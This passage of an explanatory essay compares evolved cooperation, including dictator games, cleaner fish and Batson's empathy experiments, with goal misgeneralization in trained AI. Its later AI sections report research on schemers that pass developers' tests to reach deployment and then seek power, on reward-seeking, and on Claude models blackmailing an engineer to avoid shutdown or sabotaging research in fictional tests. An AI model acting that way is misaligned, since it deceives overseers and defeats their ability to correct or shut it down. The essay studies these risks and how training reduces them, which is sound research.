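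In the second stage, both groups made the same series of one-off, anonymous decisions, including a dictator game. People from the long matches gave away 22.7% of the money, and people from the short ones gave 9.5%.

People gave more than twice as much after playing one game as after playing the other. A self-interested planner would have given nothing after either, because the dictator gained nothing by giving. A partner-valuer with a fixed alpha would have given the same amount after both. A habit could produce the difference, and so could an alpha that changes with experience.

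Beliefs about the recipients might also explain the difference in giving. The recipients had been through the first stage too, so someone who had met mostly defectors might have given less because they thought the recipient was probably selfish. To reduce this possibility, Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans and recipients who had not taken part in the first stage. Dictators gave 27.4% after the long matches and 16.5% after the short ones.

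After the games, participants also answered three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. The earlier matches had a clear effect on the 65 people who got at least one wrong, but no statistically detectable effect on the 31 who got them all right. This fits the idea that the matches changed people's automatic responses and careful thinkers overrode them. But careful thinkers may differ in other ways, and the group of 31 is small.

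Another experiment, with 122 new participants, is harder to reconcile with simple concern for others. After the same kind of first stage, participants could pay to punish someone who had treated a third person selfishly. Each unit they spent took five units from the offender, and neither the punisher nor the victim gained anything. People from the long matches punished selfishness more. An agent that only gives positive weight to everyone's payoffs wouldn't do this, because punishment lowers two people's payoffs without raising anyone's. Someone who has absorbed a norm of cooperation might do it, and Peysakhovich and Rand favor this interpretation. They argue that the matches changed people's sense of what behavior is appropriate.

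The long matches may have raised generosity, the short ones may have lowered it, or both. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because every participant played one or the other.

### The social heuristics hypothesis

David Rand and colleagues have proposed a general explanation for such results, the social heuristics hypothesis. It holds that behavior that usually benefits people in daily life becomes their automatic response. For most people, cooperation is beneficial because others can reciprocate, affect their reputation or retaliate. Their first impulse in a one-off anonymous decision is therefore to cooperate, and they realize that they could get more by being selfish only if they stop to think.

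Adam Bear and Rand modeled how such a mind could evolve in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016). In their model, a fraction p of encounters allow reciprocity and the rest are one-off. An agent can act on impulse, which is the same in both kinds of encounter, or deliberate to find out which kind it is in. Deliberating reduces its payoff by an amount that varies from one decision to the next.

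Suppose the impulse is to cooperate, and cooperation is the best choice whenever reciprocity is possible. Deliberating then helps only in one-off encounters, where it saves the agent c. It is worth doing when its cost is less than

(1 − p) × c.

With c = 1 and p = 0.8, the agent should deliberate only when doing so costs less than 0.2. Otherwise it cooperates without checking, even with partners it will never meet again. Selection favors such agents when p is high enough, but favors agents that defect on impulse and never deliberate when p is low. In the model, deliberation never evolves to make agents more cooperative.

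These agents combine two of the simplified types. They follow a rule when they act on impulse and are self-interested planners when they deliberate. They never give weight to the partner's payoff, yet they are often generous to people who can't repay them.

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis came from experiments with time limits. Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) that people contributed more to a shared pot when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least that long. Nautilus' *Selfishness Is Learned* reports that Rand later found in a meta-analysis of 51 similar studies that relying on intuition increased cooperation. But some other experiments had found no effect.

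In a 2017 registered replication by Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues, 21 laboratories agreed on the method and analysis in advance. Among all participants, contributions were practically the same under time pressure as after a forced delay (0.37 percentage points lower). When people who broke the time limits were excluded, as in the original study's analysis, contributions were about 10 points higher under time pressure.

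The second result is weaker support than it looks, because it leaves out the people under time pressure who missed the deadline, about two thirds of that group. It therefore compares the fastest third of one group with nearly everyone in the other. If people who decide quickly are also more generous, or understand the game better, this comparison would show a difference even if time pressure had no effect on anyone.

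Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) analyzed 82 experiments, with more than 29,000 participants, that used time pressure or other methods to encourage intuition. Encouraging intuition slightly increased cooperation overall, but there was no detectable effect without the six experiments that had told people to rely on their emotions. Participants told to follow their feelings may also infer that they should be kind, so these six experiments are weak evidence about intuition itself.

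The hypothesis makes two independent claims. One is that people carry over cooperation from settings where it benefits them, and the experiments with long and short matches support it. The other is that deliberation makes people more selfish, and the evidence for this is now poor.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

In some cases of animal cooperation, the cooperator's own food or offspring is at stake. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, which biologists call its clients. This benefits both, but the cleaner prefers to eat the client's protective mucus, which harms the client. When a cleaner bites off mucus, some clients chase it, while others swim away and may visit a different cleaner next time.

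Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested whether these responses make cleaners cooperate in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (2005). They replaced the clients with plastic plates that held prawn and fish flakes. The cleaners strongly preferred the prawn. As soon as a cleaner ate prawn, the experimenters used a lever to make the plate chase it or move away, but they did neither when it ate flakes. After six learning trials, the cleaners had shifted significantly toward eating flakes.

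An audience can have a similar effect. In 2006, Bshary and Grutter reported that clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one whose behavior they didn't know. Cleaners also learned to eat more of the less preferred food when this gave them access to a second, watching client. In 2011, Ana Pinto and colleagues found that cleaners cheated real clients less when other clients were present.

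Concern for the partner can't explain what the cleaners did with the plates, since a plate has no welfare. Either they had learned to expect the plate to move, as a planner would, or the bad experiences had weakened their habit of eating prawn. Their response to bystanders fits either planning or following a cue. An experiment could tell these apart by keeping the bystanders in view but unable to approach, and testing whether an experienced cleaner immediately goes back to eating what it likes.

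### Egg-laying in insect colonies

In many species of bees and wasps, workers can't mate but can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A worker that lays them puts her own sons ahead of the colony's other work. The queen or other workers often eat these eggs, a behavior called policing.

In *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. Fewer workers laid eggs in species whose colonies destroyed workers' eggs more effectively. In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in the species with higher relatedness, because policing was weaker there. This is the opposite of what would be expected from kinship alone, since workers should hold back most where they are most closely related. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing breaks down, fewer workers did lay eggs in the species with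 higher relatedness.

The honeybee shows how much difference policing can make. An earlier model by Wenseleers and colleagues predicts that without it, the proportion of workers laying eggs would evolve to

(1 − r)/(1 + r),

where r is the relatedness between workers. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so r is only about 0.3, and the formula gives 54%. In colonies with a queen, the actual proportion is around one in a thousand or lower.

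Workers refrain from laying eggs in response to chemical signals from the queen and the brood, and when these disappear, some begin to develop eggs. They don't refrain because they expect to be caught, and a honeybee worker holds back without ever having lost an egg. The species differ because selection stopped favoring egg-laying where the eggs rarely survived. If policing stopped but the signals continued, most workers would presumably go on refraining until selection changed how they respond.

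### Gaining power over another player

The recipient in a dictator game can't retaliate, and in a repeated game neither player can retaliate for what the other does in the last round. Other experiments vary one player's power to retaliate while keeping the rest of the game similar. Bolton and Zwick did this in a 1995 experiment that Bolton and colleagues describe in detail. The first player chose between splitting $4 equally and taking a larger share, which ranged from $2.20 to $3.80. In one version, the second player could reject an unequal split, which left both with nothing. In the other, called the impunity game, the second player could still reject the money but couldn't affect what the first player earned.

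Each first player played ten games with ten different partners. Over the last five, 30% of the ultimatum games and all of the impunity games ended with an unequal split that the responder accepted. When Bolton and Zwick kept the veto but hid the players' choices from the experimenter, the figure was 46%, so the power to punish mattered much more than being observed.

The players were less selfish than the 100% suggests, although this looks like the behavior of self-interested planners. The smaller shares were $1.80, $1.40, $1.00, $0.60 and $0.20, and each came up twice. A first player who took the larger share every time still left the others $10 out of $40, or 25%, which is close to what dictators usually give. Bolton and colleagues later found in an experiment that dictators decide how much to give based on the money available in the whole session, not in each game. Players in the impunity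 game may have felt that the amount the rules made them leave was already generous enough.

Partial and complete loss of power can have opposite effects. In *Less power or powerless?*, Michel Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) varied how much a responder could achieve by rejecting an offer in a modified ultimatum game. Offers fell as the responder's power shrank, as a planner's would, but rose again when the responder had no power at all. They found that the responder's complete powerlessness made proposers feel responsible for the responder.

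Neither a planner nor a partner-valuer with a fixed alpha would lower its offers as the recipient lost power and then raise them once the recipient had none. A planner would offer least to a powerless recipient. A partner-valuer's offer would fall toward the amount it wanted to give anyway and stay there. The rise at the end suggests that powerlessness can itself trigger a norm of looking after people who can't protect themselves. People with just enough power to seem like opponents may therefore be treated worse than people with none.

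Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, analyzed 39 experiments on a version of the dictator game in which the money starts with the recipient and the dictator decides how much to take. Dictators left recipients with more in this version than in the usual one, where they decide how much to give. The dictator controls the outcome in both versions, so the comparison tests the effect of how people see the money, not the effect of gaining power.

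None of these players had a history with the person in their power. Someone who gains power over a partner after years of cooperation might feel loyalty that a stranger wouldn't, or might have been waiting for a chance to exploit the partner.

### Why generosity can outlast enforcement

When enforcement ends, experienced players stop cooperating in the last round, and players in the impunity game take the larger share. These changes are good evidence that much of the earlier cooperation was a means to something else, but they don't rule out weak concern for the partner.

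Cooperation that continues is harder to interpret. A dictator who leaves $3 for a stranger may want the stranger to have the money, but may also be sharing out of habit or following a norm. Or the dictator may not fully treat the encounter as anonymous and one-off, the kind of caution that evolved in the simulations by Delton and colleagues. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* compares such gifts to tipping a waiter abroad, in a restaurant one will never visit again. The dictator might also be giving to avoid guilt. Batson designed experiments on secrecy and escape to test this possibility.

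All of these people leave $3 whether or not the recipient can retaliate. Removing retaliation tests only whether their generosity depended on it. A giver with a cooperative goal would also give differently depending on what the gift does for the other person, and the standard dictator game never varies that. In Crumpler and Grossman's experiment, people gave even though the charity gained nothing.

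A long record of cooperation can make it harder to tell why a partner keeps cooperating once retaliation is removed. Gęsiarz and Crockett explain that rats with extensive training keep pressing a lever for water that now repels them, while rats that have just learned to press it stop. The more often an action has been rewarded, the less its continuation reveals about what the animal wants. If the same is true of people, a partner who has cooperated for years under the threat of retaliation might well continue for a while after the threat is gone, so the first few cooperative acts would be weak evidence of what that partner will do later.

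## The parallel with goal misgeneralization in trained AI

Developers judge an AI system largely by what it does in training and testing, but good behavior there does not show how it will act elsewhere. Similarly, if a partner has only ever cooperated under the threat of retaliation, their record does not show how they would act without that threat. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Researchers can study this by rerunning the training and changing one thing at a time, which is impossible with evolved cooperators.

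### The CoinRun experiment

In the standard early example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions followed by reward become more likely. One network played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. It earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was at the far right end of every training level.

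Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in other places. The agent still got past the obstacles and monsters, so it had not simply failed to cope with the new levels, but it often ran past the coin and carried on to the end. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned something closer to getting to the end.

The network was tiny by today's standards, and the failure was easy to prevent once someone knew about it. Langosco's team did so by moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

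### When training is ambiguous between goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal definition of the ambiguity in such cases. Let U be the goal that training rewards and V some other goal. A policy specifies what an agent does given what it observes. Training is ambiguous between U and V if, under every set of conditions that occurs in training,

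the best policies for U = the best policies for V.

Ambiguity between goals U and V does no harm if they also agree under all other conditions. They diverge substantially if, under some other conditions, every policy that is optimal for V scores very badly on U. An agent misgeneralizes if it acts optimally for U in training but, under new conditions, acts optimally for V and scores very badly on U.

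The repeated donation game fits this definition. A developer might want an agent to maximize the two players' total payoff, and train it with tit-for-tat partners at b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9. Cooperating throughout earns each player 20, and no other policy gives a higher total or a higher payoff for the agent itself. An agent pursuing either goal would therefore do equally well in training. With a partner who always cooperates, an agent that maximizes the total keeps cooperating, and the players earn 4 a round between them. An agent that maximizes its own payoff defects, which earns it 3 a round and the partner −1, for a total of 2. Over an average match, the total falls from 40 to 20.

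Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if the method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, and the training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the method doesn't favor some equally successful agents over others. Real training methods instill some goals more easily than others, so the theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible but not how likely it is. The argument about selection within one game also shows only a possibility.

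In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. The AI could learn to predict whether the code works or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer instead mislabels some training examples, and the AI can learn to predict those mistakes, predicting the engineer scores higher than predicting the truth. They prove that every fully capable agent will then predict the engineer.

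### Matching the parts

The two problems correspond as follows.

| Evolved cooperation | Trained AI | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff structure | Training environment | Levels with the coin at the far right |
| Fitness | Reward | Reward for reaching the coin |
| Reciprocity | Intended behavior | Getting the coin |
| Partner loses the power to retaliate | Distinguishing situation | Coin lies somewhere else |

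The match between fitness and reward is mathematical as well as verbal. Biologists use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, to calculate how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning. For any trait that one can read off an AI's answers, such as length or politeness, a training step changes the average level by

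Cov(omega, s).

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and omega is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability.

Take a model that answers half its questions correctly. A training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and that of wrong answers by 0.8. If 60% of the correct answers are long and 40% of the wrong ones are, the overall share of long answers rises from 50% to

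0.5 × 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%,

although nobody rewarded length. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They tested the equation by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model was right. In different runs the suggestions were correct between 10% and 90% of the time. The equation closely predicted how far the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed over 100 training steps.

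In a population where every agent cooperates and earns 20, omega is the same for everyone, so its covariance with any motive is zero. Concern for the partner could still hitchhike in a less uniform population, for example if the agents that had it also happened to make fewer mistakes.

However, one can't identify a model's motive from its answer. For internal traits, the full equation has a second term, which covers changes in how strongly the trait is present when the model gives the same answer as before. A model's motives could change in this way while its behavior in training stayed the same.

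### Where the parallel fails

A copier such as tit for tat has no planning ability that a new situation could redirect. It can still do badly with a powerless partner, for instance by giving up 1 to provide help that is now worth only 0.5, but it isn't pursuing another goal. A self-interested planner uses its ability to predict consequences to exploit such a partner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between benign failures, in which a system stops being competent, and malign ones, in which it competently pursues the wrong objective. Only the planner's failure is malign, so the comparison between evolved cooperators and misgeneralizing AIs holds for planners but not for tit for tat.

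A copier could be said to have a goal, to match its partner's last move, which it achieves perfectly every time. The definition that Friedl and colleagues use allows this, because it requires only that the agent's behavior be optimal for some other goal, and one can construct such a goal for any behavior. The definition therefore can't separate a rule from a goal without some restriction on what counts as a goal.

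It is unclear whether the CoinRun agent had a goal or followed a rule tied to its circumstances. It got around obstacles in arrangements it had never seen, which looks like trying to reach the end of the level. But a network might do this by choosing each move from what is on the screen, without predicting where the moves lead.

Training also differs from evolution in that it repeatedly adjusts a single network, whereas selection acts on a population whose members compete. That one network can contain both a rule for one context and a goal for another. Axelrod's strings began as random letters, but a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so it has some representation of fairness, loyalty and betrayal that later training can use.

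The most useful difference from evolution is that developers choose the training. Natural selection acts only on how agents behave with partners that exist, but a developer who thinks to include powerless partners can add a thousand of them to the training set.

### Searching for distinguishing situations

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a simulated mouse in small mazes to study how many training situations need to distinguish the intended goal from an unintended one, and whether training can find such situations if the developer hasn't thought of them. In each of three tasks, the intended goal and the unintended one, which they call a proxy, favored the same behavior in most training mazes. They varied the share of mazes where the two goals favored different behavior, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and then tested the agents only on mazes of that kind.

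| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

A few mazes that distinguish the goals may not be enough to train out the proxy. Suppose each maze is scored from 0 to 1, and let q be the share of mazes that distinguish the goals. An agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most q. If q is 1% and training stops when the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, training may stop while the agent still pursues the proxy.

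Their remedy changes which mazes the agent trains on. The agent's regret in a maze is the gap between its score and the best possible score there. An adversary, another part of the training program, searches for mazes where the current agent's regret is high and gives it more of those. If the mouse ignores the cheese and heads for the corner, its regret is highest where the cheese is far from the corner, so such mazes soon make up more of its training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within 0.02 of the ideal on this measure will score at most 0.02 below the best possible in any mixture of the available mazes.

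Actual methods came closer to this ideal in some tasks than in others. With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method tested learned the intended goal when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. The most flexible adversary, which also edited mazes to make new ones, worked in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing, provided that it had exact values for the best possible scores. Without those values, it estimated regret from the best score the agent had reached in a maze. In the task with keys and chests, agents rarely reached high scores in the distinguishing mazes, so the adversary underestimated what was possible there, and the resulting agents did worse than those from ordinary training.

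If no maze distinguished the goals, the adversary could help only if its edits could create one that did. The method also needs a reward that is right in unusual cases. In the donation game, an adversary choosing partners for a self-interested planner would settle on powerless ones, because the total payoff with them falls 2 short in every round. That requires a simulator that can produce such partners and a reward that counts what happens to them. Evolution also has adversaries, such as the cuckoo, which exploits a gap in another bird's rule for feeding its young, but they test only the gaps that benefit them.

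### What earlier training leaves behind

An agent's goals can also depend on much earlier training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. Brown and Young tested all 298 agents, including those trained with a distractor object in the maze, on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in colors and shapes the agent had never seen. For each pair, they ran the agent in 100 mazes and recorded which object it went to first.

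The agents had orderly preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to score every object for each of the 108 agents trained without distractors. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape mattered more than color. The agents still valued features of the first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't have them.

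Brown and Young explain much of this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. (In the full model, some are easier than others.) Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, cross already supplies 2 of the 4, so training adds only 1 to cross and 1 to black. The final values are red 2, cross 3 and black 1. Offered a red ring and a black ring, this agent would choose the red one about 73% of the time, even though it was last rewarded for a black object.

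A version of the model that considered only the last stage of training fitted the agents worse. One that included both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model, so most of the effect comes from what the agents had trained on rather than the order. The experiments used one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single run for each training sequence.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two language models with identical alignment training, meant to instill the intended values, can end up with different values. The models differed because they had earlier trained on different documents about their intended behavior. Two AI systems that behave equally well during the same final training may therefore act differently elsewhere, much as two populations under the same rules can drift toward different mechanisms.

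### Motives that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model (2025) applies the reasoning about selection to tendencies inside an AI. A tendency gains influence to the extent that the behavior it produces leads training to strengthen it. For example, if an AI that writes code earns reward for passing tests and for a good rating from another model, at least three very different kinds of motivation could earn it the maximum reward.

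- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself and does whatever brings it.
- A schemer wants something that lies beyond training, such as some outcome in the distant future. It earns reward because this keeps training from changing it and gets it into use, where it can pursue that outcome.
- A mixture of context-dependent drives has no overall aim. One drive makes the AI pass tests when there are tests, another makes it please the rater when there is a rater, and together they cover everything that training rewards.

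The mixture resembles a bundle of cue-followers, and the reward-seeker is close to a self-interested planner whose payoff is the reward. The schemer has no exact counterpart among the four simplified agents, but it is like the spiteful player with an alpha of −0.8, which cooperated as long as its partner could respond. Once deployed, a schemer would probably seek power, because power helps with almost any long-term aim. A mixture might keep behaving as it did in training.

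The intended motivation can be at a disadvantage here, unlike in the donation game with tit-for-tat partners. If a test is faulty, an AI that wants to write good code fails it, while a reward-seeker writes whatever passes, so training favors reward-seeking over the motive the developer wanted.

But training stops well short of the maximum, and an AI may never try some of the behavior that would earn more. What it ends up with also depends on which motivations are easy to learn, and arguments about that point in different directions. Almost any of a great many possible long-term aims could make an AI scheme, which favors schemers. Working out how good behavior now serves a distant aim takes extra thought, which favors simple drives. One general aim may take less of the network to represent than dozens of drives do. Nobody knows how to weigh these arguments against one another. Redwood Research's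 *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up that extends the idea of reward-seeking to similar aims, concludes that it is "far from certain" that such motivations will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training instructions to allow the behavior that earns reward. An AI that only wants to follow instructions then loses no reward by doing so.

Developers also test a system before they release it and retrain or discard it if it does badly. This removes many reward-seekers and faulty mixtures, but a competent schemer has reason to pass the tests because being released serves its goals. Testing can therefore favor good motives or well-hidden bad ones, depending on how much the tests can detect.

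More varied training makes a patchwork of narrow rules harder to sustain, much as penalties on complexity favored planners over separate rules when agents played several games. However, *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a mathematical toy model, that more varied training also makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose each success strengthens the tendencies that produced it by 1%, training contains 1,000 successes, and reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the influence of any task-specific habit. If all the tasks are of one kind, the habit for that task and reward-seeking grow by the same factor, so the habit stays a thousand times stronger. If the successes are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each habit is strengthened only 100 times while reward-seeking is strengthened 1,000 times, and reward-seeking ends up with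 nearly eight times the influence of any single habit. The most doubtful assumption here is that reward-seeking learned in one task carries over completely to the others. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for testing such arguments by measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

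Varied training favors general aims over narrow rules, but reward-seeking and the intended goal can both be general. Which one a model learns depends on where the reward differs from the developer's intentions, and variety alone doesn't remove those differences. There is some evidence that reward-seeking grows in practice. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in July 2026 that later versions of one OpenAI model sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model.

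### Alignment training that carries over

Evolution can reward a cooperator only for what it does. Developers can also train a language model on explanations of why one action is better than another, and this seems to make a large difference. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI could blackmail an engineer to prevent its imminent shutdown. In others, the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

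Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect until the examples also included good reasoning about ethics. They then trained it on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across three kinds of test dilemma. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

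| Additional training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on advice matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the advice looked much less like the test. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehavior, while training on dilemmas like those in the test brought no such improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Its good behavior was partly tied to situations that resembled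 its training.

The content of the advice mattered a lot. Claude produced it by drafting a response and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehavior was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. In another experiment, a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

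One result closely resembles cue-following. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that earlier safety training, mostly on ordinary conversations, had attached good behavior to the Claude character, and that in an unfamiliar setting the model relied on what it had learned from human writing about how AIs behave, including science fiction.

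A model trained on reasons could learn to write good explanations without those reasons influencing its decisions. The explanations in these experiments were written for users and don't record how the model reached its decisions. Still, the training's effects carried over widely, which is evidence that it changed more than the model's style, because a habit of writing about ethics wouldn't obviously stop a model from blackmailing someone. The training could have changed the model's concern for the people involved or a norm about how Claude behaves, and these tests don't distinguish between the two.

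### The dispute over what evolution suggests

Some writers on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treat human evolution as evidence that AI goals will generalize badly. In their account, natural selection optimized our ancestors only for genetic fitness, but those ancestors evolved hunger, lust and other drives that served fitness at the time, rather than the goal of fitness itself. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, they used it to have sex without reproducing. An AI that becomes much more capable might likewise drop the behavior its developers rewarded and pursue the goals it had actually acquired.

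Kaj Sotala objects that human motives have generalized rather well. People still want food, friends, status and children, and modern readers have little trouble understanding what drives the characters in *Gilgamesh* or Homer. Eradicating smallpox was new, but people who lived thousands of years ago had also lost relatives to disease and would have cheered it. Sotala argues that if AI motives carried over to new circumstances as well as human motives have, we would generally be happy with the result.

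One reply is that drives like curiosity and altruism barely constrain what people do. The same drive can produce cave paintings in one age and rockets in another, so nobody could have predicted the later behavior from the earlier. Sotala accepts this but asks why it should be alarming if we still recognize the drives.

The objection refutes the idea that greater ability must lead to alien motives. It is less reassuring about any particular motive, because a selfish aim can persist just as well as a kind one. A self-interested planner that exploits a powerless partner hasn't changed its values. We also judge the human record by values we inherited from the people in it, so we are bound to find those people fairly sympathetic. An AI's developers are in a position more like the partner's, and from the partner's point of view the record is mixed. People are often generous to strangers who can't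 refuse an offer, but rarely to a partner in the last round of a repeated game.

Sotala also points out that evolution never selected steadily for any one thing. Bacteria that make a toxin can have an advantage at one time and a disadvantage at another, depending on what the bacteria around them do. An AI developer can reward a single goal throughout training, and Sotala expects this to produce much more reliable alignment. A steady reward removes one source of confusion, but the reward in CoinRun was steady too. The agent got it only for reaching the coin, and still learned to run to the end of the level.

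## How experiments infer motives from behavior

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to find out what the CoinRun agent had learned. Psychologists study the motives of people and animals in much the same way. They change something that would affect behavior under one motive but not under another, keep everything else the same, and see whether behavior changes.

If the manufacturer in the earlier example kept lending to its supplier after finding a cheaper one, its need for parts couldn't fully explain the loans. But it might have another selfish reason, such as protecting its reputation with other firms. An experiment of this kind can rule out one explanation without showing which of the others is correct.

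The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues have used this method for decades to study empathy, which Batson defines as feelings such as sympathy and compassion for someone in need. People who feel empathy tend to help more, but they might do so for selfish reasons. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, defend the hypothesis that empathy produces an ultimate goal of benefiting the person in need. Batson's group tested this hypothesis against one selfish explanation at a time.

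### Declining to help in secret

People who feel empathy might help because they expect others to think badly of them if they refuse. In that case, empathy should increase helping only when other people will know about a refusal. Jim Fultz and colleagues, including Batson, tested this prediction in 1986.

In their main experiment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, participants thought they were in a study of how people form impressions. They read two notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student from another state who hoped to find a friend. The experimenters told some participants to imagine how Janet felt, to increase their empathy, and told others to be objective and concentrate on how she got her message across. All of them then received an unexpected invitation to a study of long-term relationships, in which they would spend time with Janet, and wrote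 down how much time they would give.

In the private version, the notes and the reply were each sealed in an envelope, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked. In the public version, the experimenter also read the notes, the reply had no envelope, and Janet would find out about a refusal.

Participants who felt more empathy offered more help in both versions. The same was true in a separate study where participants believed that nobody, including the person in need, would ever know if they declined. Fear of disapproval may still have influenced some participants, but it can't explain the link between empathy and helping in private.

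### Leaving instead of helping

Another selfish explanation is that people help to stop the unpleasant feeling of watching someone suffer. Walking away would also stop it, so people with this motive should often leave if they can. People who want the other person to be better off should help even when leaving is easy.

In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals as she worked on a task. After the second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each participant to take her place. If they refused, some participants could go home, while others would have to watch eight more trials.

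To vary empathy, the researchers showed participants a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her values and interests were either very similar to the participant's own or very different. Each condition had 11 participants. The table compares the two predictions with what the participants did.

| Condition | Prediction if people help to end their own discomfort | Prediction if empathy produces concern | Agreed to take the shocks |
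|---|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, free to leave | Few help | Few help | 18% |
| Low empathy, must keep watching | Many help | Many help | 64% |
| High empathy, free to leave | Few help | Many help | 91% |
| High empathy, must keep watching | Many help | Many help | 82% |

The predictions differ only for people who felt high empathy and were free to leave. Ten of those 11 took the shocks, compared with two of the 11 who were free to leave but felt little empathy. The groups were very small, but chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large. Batson's group found the same pattern in further experiments that varied the person in need and the way of making it easy to leave.

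However, showing participants a similar or dissimilar Elaine may have changed more than their empathy. For example, participants might have thought that a similar person would make a good friend. An experiment separates two motives cleanly only if the change it makes doesn't introduce a third motive.

### When helping becomes more painful

In one variant, published in 1983, participants learned that they would receive the highest of four shock levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". This time, even people who reported considerable empathy were much less likely to help if they could leave, as predicted for people who help to end their own discomfort.

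This doesn't refute the hypothesis that they cared, because a high enough cost can outweigh a cooperative goal. Let c be the pain of the shocks and d the discomfort of watching, which counts only if the participant would have to stay. With alpha and b as before, the participant helps if

alpha × b + d > c.

Suppose alpha × b is 2 for someone with high empathy, and having to watch adds a d of 2. If c is 1 for mild shocks, this person helps even when free to leave, because 2 is more than 1. If c is 3 for severe shocks, they leave when they can, because 2 is less than 3, but help when they have to stay and watch, because 4 is more than 3. The same concern for Elaine can therefore produce the "altruistic" pattern with mild shocks and the "egoistic" pattern with severe ones.

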